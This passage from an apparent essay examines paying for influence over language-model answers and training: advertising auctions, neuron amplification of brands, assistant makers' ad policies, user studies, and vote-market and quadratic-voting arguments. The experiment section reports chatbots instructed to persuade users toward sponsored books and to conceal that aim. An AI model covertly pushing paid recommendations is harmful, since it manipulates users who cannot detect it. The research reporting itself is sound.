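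Fine-tuning a model for every question would take far too much computation, so the platform approximates the result. A model given short descriptions of the advertisers writes several candidate replies. Each advertiser's own model scores all the candidates, and the platform calculates how likely the reference model is to write each one. The platform then picks one at random, favoring replies that have high scores and that the reference model is likely to write.

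Soumalias and colleagues reject the ordinary VCG payment because its guarantee requires the exact best distribution over all possible replies, which no one can compute. They instead use a payment based on the work of the economist Jean-Charles Rochet, who in 1987 tied truthful payments to cycle monotonicity, a condition on closed loops of misreports. Their rule for drawing a reply meets this condition with any number of candidate replies, so honesty is each advertiser's best strategy even when the approximation is poor. The guarantee covers both the advertiser's scores and the strength of its preference, whereas the token auction did not cover the scores.

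They also adjust the charge so that an advertiser with no interest in any candidate pays nothing. The expected charge is then $\tau$ times the KL divergence between the candidates' odds with the advertiser and their odds without it, so an advertiser pays according to how far it shifts those odds. For a fixed list of candidates, this is the same charge that Sun and colleagues derived for training, and it reproduces the 0.03 that the honest emergency ward paid.

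Suppose there are two candidate replies, one of which names a music school, and the two would be equally likely without the school's bid. The school values the reply that names it at 1 and the other at 0, and $\tau$ is 1.

| | Stays out | Reports 1 honestly | Claims 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the reply that names the school | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| True value to the school | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
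| Charge | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Value minus charge | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

A reply can hurt an advertiser that made no bid, for example by recommending its rival. Soumalias and colleagues explain that no truthful charge can guarantee every participant a gain while the replies converge on the best distribution. They can guarantee only that an advertiser won't end up with a loss if it gives no candidate reply a negative value.

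The test of MOSAIC used Llama-2-7B and 50 made-up questions, each with two invented advertisers and 25 random seeds, for 1,250 runs. When the model that wrote the candidates was given no information about the advertisers, the replies almost never named them and the advertisers gained nothing. When it was given that information, four candidates gave a better approximation than 20 had without it, and 20 came close to the estimated optimum. MOSAIC took about as much computing as five ordinary queries. With the adjusted charge, an advertiser's net gain correlated more strongly with the value it got from the replies (0.8, against 0.4 without the adjustment).

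"Useful to the user" here means close to the reference model, and none of this measured what users think of the replies. A reply can be close to the reference model in wording and still recommend the wrong shop. In one sample reply, two advertisers are the first two items in a numbered list of ways to learn an instrument, as though the assistant had picked them on merit. The platform collects the advertisers' payments and also chooses $\tau$, which determines how well the user is protected.

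Soumalias and colleagues suggest the auction for any case where it is reasonable to charge money, and Duetting and Zuo mention stakeholders in a company whose models write a joint report. The company case is much easier to defend, because the bidders are largely the people the report affects. The ward and the clinic could bid on individual answers in the same way, without changing the shared model for anyone else, but patients also read those answers and don't bid.

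### Turning up a brand inside the model

A more recent design sells influence over the model's internal workings instead of its text. In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for the neurons that make a model more likely to name a particular brand. They measure each neuron's effect on fill-in-the-blank prompts for which the brand is the natural answer, then subtract its average effect on competing brands. During an answer, the platform doubles the activity of the chosen neurons and then rescales the whole layer so that the text stays coherent. The advertiser buys a number of neurons for the platform to amplify.

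Each advertiser gets a menu of amounts and prices, and the prices depend on the other advertisers' bids. The platform picks the option that is the best deal according to the advertiser's own bid, so an advertiser can't get a better deal by bidding falsely. The researchers train a neural network to set prices that maximise revenue plus a weighted score for answer quality, with the weight chosen by the platform.

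Yun and colleagues tested the amplification on 100 pairs of brands with three small open models (of 4 to 8 billion parameters), and on 20 sets of three brands with one of those models. Amplifying more of a brand's neurons made the model name the brand more often, and the brands interfered with each other only a little. The method works only in a narrow range, because multiplying the activity by 1.5 had little effect and by 3 often made the model repeat the brand name over and over.

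The guarantee of honest bidding could fail because of the little interference that remains. An advertiser's bid doesn't affect its own prices, but it does affect its rivals' prices. If rival brands crowd out its own, it could gain from a false bid that makes the rivals buy less, which the proof assumes can't happen.

In one published example, a user who has watched the news about a humanitarian crisis wants to donate "somewhere credible and useful". At a price of zero, the answer mentions the Red Cross briefly. At 0.372, it adds detail and a link to the charity's website, and at 0.419, the charity appears much earlier in the answer. The prices come from simulated bidders, and the researchers drew each bidder's value for a click at random between 0 and 1.

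Giving answer quality more weight raised the quality score and lowered revenue, in some settings to zero. With no weight on quality, the auction earned more than VCG. A language model judges the answers, and the quality score is the average of its ratings for relevance and coherence. Neither rating would fall if the user mistook a paid recommendation for an honest one. The advert gets a separate rating, with full marks if it fits "seamlessly" into the answer.

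### What assistant makers say they won't sell

The largest assistant makers don't claim to run anything like these auctions, and two have publicly ruled them out. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid tiers. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles, including "answer independence", which begins "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI also says it will label ads clearly and keep them separate from the answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a broader commitment in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. He said the most important principle was that the company would not accept money to influence answers. Taken literally, that would exclude paid weight in training as well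 as a token auction.

The test began in the United States on 9 February. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeats the sentence word for word and explains that the company picks advertisements by matching them to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier reactions to advertisements. Advertisers therefore pay for a place beside the answer. OpenAI doesn't show advertisements near topics such as health or politics, or to users it believes to be under 18. In March it announced an expansion to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The principle stayed the same through these updates.

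The promise covers only the answers, and OpenAI says it will add further advert formats and ways of buying. In January it described adverts that users could question directly before a purchase. A conversation with an advert is hard to keep separate from a conversation with the assistant. The company has also changed its mind about advertising before. In 2024 Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), which links the reversal to internal projections of a $14 billion loss.

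Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, took the stricter position on 4 February (the date is from Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free*). *Claude is a space to think* states that "Claude will remain ad-free" and rules out sponsored links beside a conversation, advertisers' influence on responses, and product placements that the user didn't ask for. Anthropic argues that even adverts kept separate from responses would reward the company for keeping people in conversation longer, when the most useful exchange might be a short one. It adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on them.

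Anthropic also leaves open the possibility of changing its policy. It promises to explain its reasons if it needs to revisit the policy, and it accepts that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so the policy costs it less than it would a company with hundreds of millions of free users. The public has only each company's word, with no outside audit. But the companies evidently think users would object to paid answers, since one of them sells advertising and still promises to keep it out of the answers.

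### What readers notice

Users might object less if they could see the influence and discount it. Two experiments suggest that they mostly can't.

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot on OpenAI's models that worked a relevant product into its answers. They assigned 179 participants to a version with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or adverts with a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no adverts. Many saw that the chatbot had named a product but didn't think of this as advertising. Participants rated answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than answers with no adverts. With the disclosure, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive.

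*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people chose as well as what they thought. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each picked a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

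Participants named the books they thought were promoted. The detection score below is the share of those books that were actually sponsored, or zero for participants who noticed no promotion.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
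| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect, and the difference between the chatbot and the search page was not statistically significant. The large increase came when the model promoted the books in its own words. This is some evidence that OpenAI's separation of adverts from answers matters. The neutral chatbot is the version closest to OpenAI's approach, although OpenAI also labels its adverts and sets them apart.

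The effect in the experiment was probably larger than an auction would produce, because the researchers told the model to push certain books, while a modest bid would shift its answer only slightly. The stakes were also low. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions, so Salvi and colleagues found no sign that persuaded readers valued their books less. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions and by 1.2 points on the search page. Random sponsorship helps to explain why most people stood by their choice, because the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest. In a market, the seller with the largest profit margin can often bid the most, even if its product is worse.

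### Whether a label is enough

Paid content is usually labelled, which answers the complaint that the platform hid the payment. But in the book experiment, the warning and labels cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. People who had seen the labels throughout were as likely as the others to change their minds once the researchers explained the sponsorship, which suggests that many hadn't taken the labels in. In the study by Tang and colleagues, very few participants clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the adverts instead. A chatbot that answers such questions honestly might work better than a small notice, but neither experiment tested that.

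A company guided by user ratings would also learn to leave adverts unlabelled, because unlabelled adverts made the chatbot seem more helpful and labelled ones made it less trusted. The chatbot told to conceal its aim sold far fewer sponsored books than the one that persuaded openly, but it still sold almost twice as many as the search page.

It is also unclear what a label on a blended answer would mark. OpenAI can draw a box around an advert because it is separate from the answer, but in the token auction every word comes from a mixture of the bidders' models. The second-price charge does show whether each bidder's bid changed a given word, so a platform could in principle highlight the words that someone paid for. But one changed word affects everything after it, so an accurate label would soon cover the whole text. With MOSAIC, the platform could show the reference model's reply beside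 the sponsored one. Users could then see what the advertisers' money changed, but this would lengthen the page, require an extra query, and probably make the influence worth less to advertisers.

Paid weight in training is even harder to label, because it influences every answer to some degree and there may be no unpaid version of the model for comparison. A provider could at most publish who paid and how much weight they got. A patient who learned that the emergency ward had outbid the clinic would know why the assistant was blunt, but would have no other version to use.

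## The case against selling influence over shared values

When one hospital ward outbids another for influence over a shared model, a patient can get a blunt answer because of a sale they took no part in. Opponents of selling influence think money is the wrong way to decide how a model treats people who have to live with the result. They would object even if every patient knew about the sale, every group reported honestly and the provider calculated every charge correctly. Some of their reasons apply to far fewer models than others.

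### An equal say in a common rule

When people have to live under the same rule, none of them has an obvious claim to more say in it than the rest, which is why each citizen gets one vote. A shared model is like such a rule, because no group can keep using it and opt out of the behaviours it dislikes. On this view, group 1 shouldn't overrule groups 2 and 3 just because it can pay more. *Vote Markets, Democracy and Relational Egalitarianism* (2022) traces the wrong of selling votes to a similar idea, that people should relate to each other as equals when they decide things together. Selling a vote could then be wrong even if it didn't change who won.

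The usual reply is that equal votes ignore how much people have at stake. In *Vote Markets*, Freiman (2014) imagines an election in which 50.01% of voters barely prefer candidate A, while the other 49.99% care so much that they will all emigrate if A wins. He thinks it would plausibly be better for B to win. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it, so equal votes are fair only when the stakes are roughly equal. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on AI alignment, draws on the philosopher John Broome's related view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength.

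A group's stake isn't the same as what it can pay, so this doesn't support charges, though their supporters might think it does. Here is how influence would divide among the three groups from the earlier example.

| Group | Wants | Equal say | In proportion to payment | In proportion to well-being at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cautious | 33% | 56% | 34% |
| 2 | permissive | 33% | 33% | 49% |
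| 3 | permissive | 33% | 11% | 16% |

The cautious side has a majority only if influence is allocated by payment. So where wealth is unequal, the proportional principle is more an objection to the sale than a defence of it.

The weak point of weighting influence by stakes is that someone has to find out what the stakes are. If the provider simply asks, groups can exaggerate without paying for it. An outsider can estimate some stakes, for example by counting how many patients each hospital treats, but can only guess at others, such as how much a religious group minds a joke. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, accept that different stakeholders may deserve different weights at different stages of a model's development. They want a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to set those weights, which would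 give people an equal say over the weights instead of over the model.

### When money crosses into politics

A sale also turns economic inequality into political inequality. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer accepted that money could decide who owns a yacht, but he thought it shouldn't decide who holds political power. He called bans on selling such power "blocked exchanges". John Rawls argued that political liberties must have a "fair value", meaning that equally able and motivated citizens should have roughly the same chance of influencing politics whatever their wealth. An equal right to bid doesn't meet that standard when one group can bid ten times as much as another.

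Freiman, who defends legal vote markets, points out that banning the sale of votes hasn't produced political equality. He quotes Rawls as saying that the wealthy usually control political life. Rawls's remedies were to reduce inequality of wealth and to limit the money in campaigns, and Freiman argues that both would restrain vote buyers just as well. A cap on bought votes might be easier to enforce than campaign finance law, because the state could refuse to count votes above the limit. An AI provider could likewise refuse to count weight above a limit.

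Freiman also expects votes to be cheap, so poor people wouldn't face offers too large to refuse. Two candidates for county commissioner in Dodge County, Georgia, bid between $20 and $40 per vote, even though only 31 votes out of about 11,000 separated them. But low prices also make it cheap to buy many votes. At $40 each, the 32 extra votes needed to reverse the result would have cost $1,280.

In *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth* (2017), Archer, Engelen and Ivanković examine whether any restrictions could keep the rich from dominating a vote market. Their test case is a scheme by the philosopher James Stacey Taylor, who doesn't support vote markets himself. Taylor imagines a society of 30 poor people with $10,000 each, 60 middle-class people with $500,000 each and 10 rich people with $100 million each. A vote costs $1 from a poor person, $50 from a middle-class person and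 $10,000 from a rich person, which makes everyone about equally tempted to sell. Buyers must buy votes in $10,303 packages that match the society's makeup, with three votes from poor people, six from middle-class people and one from a rich person.

One package therefore costs more than a poor person owns. A single rich person could buy every vote in the society for $103,030, or about 0.1% of that person's wealth, while 11 poor people would have to spend nearly everything they own to do the same. Taylor also requires competing buyers to have equal budgets. Archer and colleagues answer that the competitors could be two parties that both represent the rich, and that forcing every party to match the budget would shut out parties of the poor. A low cap on budgets would solve this, but people would then sell few votes, and at fixed prices, so the market would show little about how strongly people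 feel. They conclude that a vote market can't both avoid the tyranny of wealth and deliver its supposed benefits.

The same dilemma affects charges for a shared model. Suppose the provider caps every group's payment at $25,000, but group 1 should pay $40,000 for the cautious model. The provider could let group 1 have it for $25,000. But lying would then be profitable again, because group 2 could claim that the permissive model is worth $41,000 to it, win, and pay $25,000 for a result worth $30,000. Or the provider could refuse to let group 1 win, which would give the same result as a majority vote.

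Giving everyone equal money to spend on votes doesn't fix the problem if people can also sell their votes. Archer and Wilson (2014) replied to Freiman in *Against Vote Markets* that poor people would still have more reason than rich people to take the cash.

### People who never bid

Bachmann and colleagues count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public, whether or not they have an economic interest in it. The VCG formula includes only the groups that report. Suppose the permissive model would be better for patients by an amount worth $30,000. With patients included, it beats the cautious model by $70,000 to $50,000. Because patients don't bid, group 1 still gets the cautious model and still pays $40,000, which equals the loss to the other bidders but excludes the loss to patients.

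A provider could let a patients' association bid on patients' behalf. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using intermediaries such as advocacy groups and regulators for decisions too technical for most of the public, though not specifically in an auction. In an auction, the association would need money to bid, and whoever set its budget would largely decide how much patients' interests counted.

Defenders of vote markets argue that harm to outsiders is not enough to justify a ban. Freiman discusses an example from the economist Greg Mankiw, in which three voters decide on a project that costs $9, or $3 each in tax. Andy values it at $8, and Ben and Carl value it at nothing. If Andy pays Ben $4 for his vote, Andy and Ben each come out $1 ahead, and Carl loses $3. Freiman, following the political philosopher Michael Sandel, notes that Carl would have been just as badly off if Andy had persuaded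 Ben instead, and nobody would want to ban persuasion. That is a fair reply, but persuasion at least leaves Carl free to change Ben's mind with a better argument instead of having to outbid Andy.

Another reply is that money already shapes models. Owners decide how a model should behave, large customers ask for changes and get them, and companies pay the people who rate responses. Freiman makes a similar argument about elections. He argues that a candidate who promises farm subsidies to corn growers is offering them money for their votes, and that since this is legal, paying voters cash should be legal too. Sandel agrees that the two practices are alike but concludes that the subsidy promise is also wrong.

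Opponents of selling influence over models can follow Sandel here, and some criticise current practice just as severely. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn that a single powerful system meant to serve all of humanity would probably end in a "tyranny of creator values". Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. According to a summary from their research group, MINT (*Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, 2025), they found that none of these methods gives a model political legitimacy on questions where reasonable people disagree. If they are right, the great influence owners already have doesn't justify selling more of it.

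Paid raters are a weak comparison for groups that buy influence, because the company pays the raters, whereas the groups would pay the company. Raters are hired to apply the company's standard, for example to judge which of two answers is less harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such ratings usually record how well an answer meets a criterion, not what the raters want for themselves. A rater who used the job to push a personal agenda would be doing it badly, while a group that buys weight in training is paying to push its own agenda.

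### Reasons and prices

Some opponents think a price misrepresents what a value is. Sandel, whom Freiman quotes at length, compares voting with jury service. People called for jury service may not hire substitutes, because it is a public duty and not private property. "To outsource them is to demean them," he writes of such duties. The philosopher Debra Satz adds that voters should deliberate together about the common good, and that a market treats them as consumers.

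Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters to them and shouldn't be the final target of AI training. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up their answers doesn't settle whether the model should write those stories, and a fair rule might give the copyright holders a veto.

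A bid doesn't show a group's reasons for making it. Group 1 might offer $50,000 because it has evidence that permissive answers injure patients, or because it fears bad publicity. It would pay the same amount either way, although the other groups should give in only to the evidence.

The alternative is for the people concerned to agree on standards. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral principles. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, added that the principles should come from a fair process and that developers owe a justification to the people a system affects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that fit the model's role, such as those of a good assistant, and that developers can justify to each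 stakeholder "on grounds that none can reasonably reject". A losing group could reasonably reject "the others paid more" as a justification, unless it had agreed to settle the matter that way.

Freiman replies that this argument would justify far too much if it became law. A farmer who votes for subsidies out of self-interest isn't thinking of the common good either, and nobody wants to prosecute him. Freiman imagines a state that quietly disregards any vote that fails some standard of the common good, without stigma or coercion. Most democrats would be uneasy about this policy. If they reject it, he argues, they can't ban vote sales on the ground that sold votes serve private interests.

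This is a strong argument against a criminal ban on selling votes, which Freiman wants to lift. It is weaker against a provider that declines to sell influence over training. The provider doesn't take away any say people already have, and it can still listen to self-interested requests without ranking them by how much people offer to pay.

A harder problem for the justification view is that the groups may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that people would hypothetically accept, and they expect a few principles to be easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome. They may be right, but somebody has to work out what everyone would accept. If the provider does this, it gains influence over the model without paying for it or winning a vote.

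Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow that people can fairly agree to compensate someone for a harm, so their view leaves room for some payments. If all three groups had agreed beforehand to settle their disputes by VCG payments, each could justify the result to the others by pointing to that agreement. Patients, who weren't party to the agreement, would still be owed a separate justification.

### One vote each and one vote per share

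Democracies ban buying votes in elections, but many companies give shareholders one vote per share, and anyone may buy as many shares as they can afford. Few people think the largest shareholder wrongs the smallest by outvoting them.

Buying votes is easier to justify in a company than in an election, partly because a person who buys more shares also takes on more of the losses if the company is run badly. Somebody who buys ten ballots doesn't bear ten times the consequences of a bad government. Buying influence over a shared model is more like buying ballots, because what a group pays depends on what the other bidders lose, not on how well the model later works. Shareholders who dislike a decision can also sell their shares, whereas a citizen would have to emigrate. Shareholders mostly vote on how to run an investment, and they can't vote away the legal rights of the company's workers or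 neighbours.

The objection to selling influence is strongest when people outside the sale have to live with the result, when they can't easily leave, and when the decision affects their rights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that disagreement does little damage when an AI system barely affects outsiders, because each party can run its own system, but can lead to conflict or exploitation when outsiders are affected. Gabriel argues in a separate essay that some AI systems are subject to egalitarian norms of justice because of where they are deployed. Such systems need a public justification, must support citizens' rights, and should be judged partly by how they affect the worst-off.

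Unlike the users of a public model, the members of a club have agreed to share costs and decisions, and they can settle by payment anything that concerns only themselves.

### Hospitals and a public assistant

Suppose three hospitals pay jointly for a model that drafts discharge letters and answers questions from staff and patients. Each signed a contract, has a budget and can leave when the contract ends. It is hard to object if they bid over the format of the letters or over which speciality gets the next round of training. A hospital that loses the bidding over format may get longer letters than it wanted. But leaving may be harder than it looks if the hospital has built its record system around the model.

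The overdose question is different, even though the emergency ward and the psychiatric clinic both have budgets and both agreed to share a model. Patients read those answers, and they weren't part of the agreement. They can't look for another assistant in an emergency, and the model's wording could affect whether someone gets help in time. The hospitals should first decide, on clinical grounds, which answers are acceptable. If several are, and the choice between them is only about staff workload or house style, the hospitals could reasonably bid over it.

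Selling influence over a public assistant that answers questions about tax, benefits and voting is much harder to justify. People who need the service have to use it, because they can't take a question about their benefits to another government. A wrong or discouraging answer can cost a person money that the law entitles them to, so a group that pays to change those answers is buying influence over other people's rights.

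Some payments would be harmless even here. A charity might fund extra training in a minority language, and nobody would lose by it as long as answers in other languages didn't get worse. No one would be made worse off, so the VCG charge for the change would be close to zero.

Commercial assistants fall somewhere in between. Users can switch to a competitor in a minute, as they might over any other flaw in a product, but switching doesn't help much if a few companies supply nearly everyone and all of them sell influence. Users also have to know about the influence to leave because of it, and most people in the book experiment didn't notice it.

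### What it costs to refuse money

A provider that won't charge groups still has to stop them from exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that doing so without payments can lose at least $(k-1)/k$ of the achievable welfare, where $k$ is the number of labellers. With ten labellers, the loss can be at least 90%.

The proof treats training as an election in which the labellers vote. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory, implies that a truthful voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one labeller is terrible if all the others want the opposite, and choosing between two fixed options is terrible if neither is worth much to anybody. More data doesn't help, because the problem remains even when the method has every labeller's exact reported preferences. A majority vote is truthful when there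 are only two models to choose from, so this result doesn't apply to the example with a cautious and a permissive model, but a real training run has far more than two possible outcomes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe responses by a fixed list of features, such as bluntness and length. They avoid the limit by assuming that training can adjust the average level of each feature independently. Their method estimates how much each labeller likes each feature and takes the median across labellers. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

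Using the median makes exaggeration useless. Suppose the ward rates bluntness at +10 and two clinics each rate it at −1. The sum is +8, so a provider that adds up preferences trains a blunt model. The median is −1, so a provider that uses the median trains a guarded one, and the ward could not change that by claiming +1,000. But the ward's +10 may be honest, and the median ignores the strength of honest preferences too.

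Under these assumptions, a labeller can gain from lying only by an amount of order $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$. Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, and $\kappa_i$ measures how well that labeller's comparisons cover the possible models. The trained model falls short of the best one by an amount of order

$$\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa\, k\sqrt{d/n},$$

with $\kappa$ a similar measure of coverage for the best model. The first term shrinks as more labellers join. The second grows, and to hold it steady when the number of labellers doubles, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons. The method therefore suits a large crowd that supplies a lot of data. It promises little to three hospitals, because the first term is small only when labellers far outnumber features.

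Wojtowicz and colleagues offer opponents another option, which is to keep adding up people's welfare but set a limit on how badly anyone may do. They measure each person's welfare $U_n$ against a model that chooses at random between two answers, and look for the model that solves

$$\max \sum_n w_n U_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_n \ge b_n \text{ for every } n.$$

The designer chooses the weights $w_n$ and the floors $b_n$, and a floor can protect a group as well as an individual. The calculation is fairly simple if each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features, because every floor is then a linear condition on the model's average effects. The solution is the same as maximising welfare with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor.

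In the three-group example, a model could give permissive answers some of the time. A floor for group 1 would have these effects, based on the well-being figures.

| Floor for group 1 | Permissive answers | Group 1 | Groups 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −25 | +48 | +23 |
| May lose half of the most it could gain | 75% | −12.5 | +24 | +11.5 |
| May not do worse than under random answers | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

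Full protection eliminates the benefit here because there is only one question and the groups want opposite things. With more questions, the provider can give group 1 what it wants on a topic the others hardly care about, so less of the benefit is usually lost.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the idea on 2,387 people's preferences over chatbot responses. They calculated the results from fitted preferences and didn't retrain a chatbot. Maximising total welfare alone left some people worse off than random answers would have, as did pooling feedback and following a randomly drawn participant. Floors on individual welfare removed those losses but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it further. Most of that reduction came from a small number of people whose preferences could be accommodated only by substantially lowering everyone else's welfare.

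A floor of this kind applies to a person's average over all questions, so a model could give someone wrong information about their benefits and still meet the floor by giving them better recipes. An opponent who objects to the sale of public answers because they affect rights would need separate limits for those answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues also acknowledge that setting the floors concentrates power in whoever does it, and they leave the question of who should do it to governance.

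Floors can also reward lying. Suppose all three groups want the same thing on a second topic, and group 1's gain there counts towards its floor. If group 1 pretends not to care about that topic, it still gets what it wants there, and the provider has to give more cautious answers on the first topic to meet group 1's floor.

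## The case for equal budgets of voice credits

Training a model on the median of groups' reports stops them from exaggerating but ignores how strongly they feel. An equal budget of voice credits, which can be spent only on votes, would let a group push hard on one issue by giving up influence on the rest. In most such proposals, the number of credits a group spends on an issue is the square of the number of votes it casts. Economists call this rule quadratic voting, and they first proposed it for buying votes with real money.

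### Why the price is a square

A flat price per vote gives the keenest voter far too much power. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, imagine votes that cost $1 each. One supporter gains $1,000 if a project goes ahead, and each opponent loses $50. Everyone believes that one more vote raises their side's chance of winning by one percentage point. A vote is then worth $10 to the supporter and 50 cents to an opponent, so the supporter buys many votes and the opponents buy none. The supporter wins even against 21 opponents, who together lose $1,050, more than the supporter gains.

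Under quadratic voting, one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. Each extra vote costs more than the last, and voters stop buying when the next vote costs more than it is worth to them. Let $u$ be what a voter gains if their side wins, and let $p$ be the amount by which one extra vote raises the chance of that. A voter who buys $v$ votes can expect a benefit of $p\,u\,v$ and pays $v^2$. The difference is largest when the benefit of a little more voting, $p\,u$, equals its cost, $2v$, which gives

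$$v = \frac{p}{2}\,u.$$

If $p$ is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, and the side with more at stake wins. Pro now buys 5 votes and each Con buys a quarter of a vote (the theory allows fractions), so 21 Cons win by 5.25 to 5.

Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price gives the right result for every possible set of stakes. If $v$ votes cost $v^a$, the same calculation makes votes proportional to $u^{1/(a-1)}$. The table shows how many more votes a voter buys than someone with half as much at stake.

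| Cost of $v$ votes | Votes bought, compared with someone who has half the stake |
|---|---|
| $v^{1.1}$ | 1,024 times as many |
| $v^{1.5}$ | 4 times |
| $v^2$ | 2 times |
| $v^3$ | 1.4 times |
| $v^{11}$ | 1.07 times |

As the price of each extra vote gets closer to constant, the voter with the strongest preference comes to decide the outcome alone. If the price rises very steeply with each vote, everyone casts about the same number, as in an ordinary election.

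### The chance of changing the result

The derivation assumes that all voters see the same chance of being pivotal, though they have no particular reason to. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) drops that assumption and works out how self-interested voters would behave. In the model, voters choose between two options, and a very close vote produces a result somewhere between them. Each voter's stakes are drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows, but voters know only their own stakes.

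They find that the chance of being pivotal is nearly equal for almost all voters when there are many of them, and that the expected loss of welfare shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. Exceptions arise when the average voter favours one side and the result switches sharply between the options. A voter with an extreme stake on the other side may then buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance that the electorate contains such a person is roughly inversely proportional to its size.

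Small groups reach an efficient result less reliably. Posner and Weyl describe one voter with an extreme stake who faces several moderate opponents. Only that voter knows about the extreme stake, and so expects a wider margin than the opponents do, buys too few votes, and can lose even though the opponents care less in total. In the simulations they cite, groups of a few dozen nearly always reach an efficient result. A public assistant has more than enough users for that, but three hospitals are too few.

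### From money to credits

In the original version, voters pay in money and the organiser shares the proceeds equally among them. Posner and Weyl give an example with thirty people. Ten are like Anne, who gains $1,600 from a project, ten are like Bruce, who loses $800, and ten are like Carla, who loses $400. Each vote has a one in a hundred chance of deciding the outcome. Anne buys eight votes for $64, Bruce buys four for $16, Carla buys two for $4, and everyone gets $28 back. The project passes, though a majority opposed it. Bruce still ends up $788 worse off and Carla $376, so the refund covers very little of their loss.

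If the three groups that share a model voted this way, with the same chance of being pivotal, their votes would be in the ratio 50 to 30 to 10. The cautious model would win, as it did under the VCG payment, because group 1's wealth lets it pay more for the same well-being. Lalley and Weyl acknowledge that using real money may be unjust where wealth is unequal, citing Ben Laurence and Itai Sher, and also Josiah Ober.

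Votes bought at a quadratic price are also open to the objection that people should have an equal say in a common rule. Posner and Weyl reply that quadratic voting would produce fairer results than the present system. Critics can answer that writing an advantage for the wealthy into the voting rule is worse than failing to stop lobbyists, because the state would be showing poorer citizens that it doesn't mind if they have less of a say.

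Equal budgets of credits largely answer this objection. *Quadratic Voting* (2018), a blog post with the same title as Lalley and Weyl's article, describes Weyl's preferred version, in which every voter gets perhaps 100 credits a year to use in any referendums that come up. If Ann casts more votes than Bob on one issue because she saved credits on others, Bob has no complaint, since he could have done the same. But credits help patients only if they get a budget too, and the provider would still have to protect some answers, such as those about overdoses, from any vote.

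Replacing money with credits also changes the assumptions the theory needs. A voter can spend leftover money on groceries, but leftover credits can only be used for later votes. Lalley and Weyl therefore assume a long series of decisions, each too small to change what a saved credit is worth to a voter. They also assume that society considers the distribution of credits fair, in the sense that the best decision is the one with the highest total value measured in credits. This second assumption is strong because it settles by definition whose stakes are larger.

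Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, formally model a single election with equal budgets. They argue that the efficiency results for the money version carry over when the electorate is large, since each voter spends so little that even a small budget is enough. But voters spend little in the money version because they have other uses for money. In the fixed-budget model, leftover credits are worth nothing, so voters have no reason to hold any back. If there is only one yes-or-no question, everyone can spend the whole budget on it, and the result is the same as a majority vote.

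### Two issues and 100 credits each

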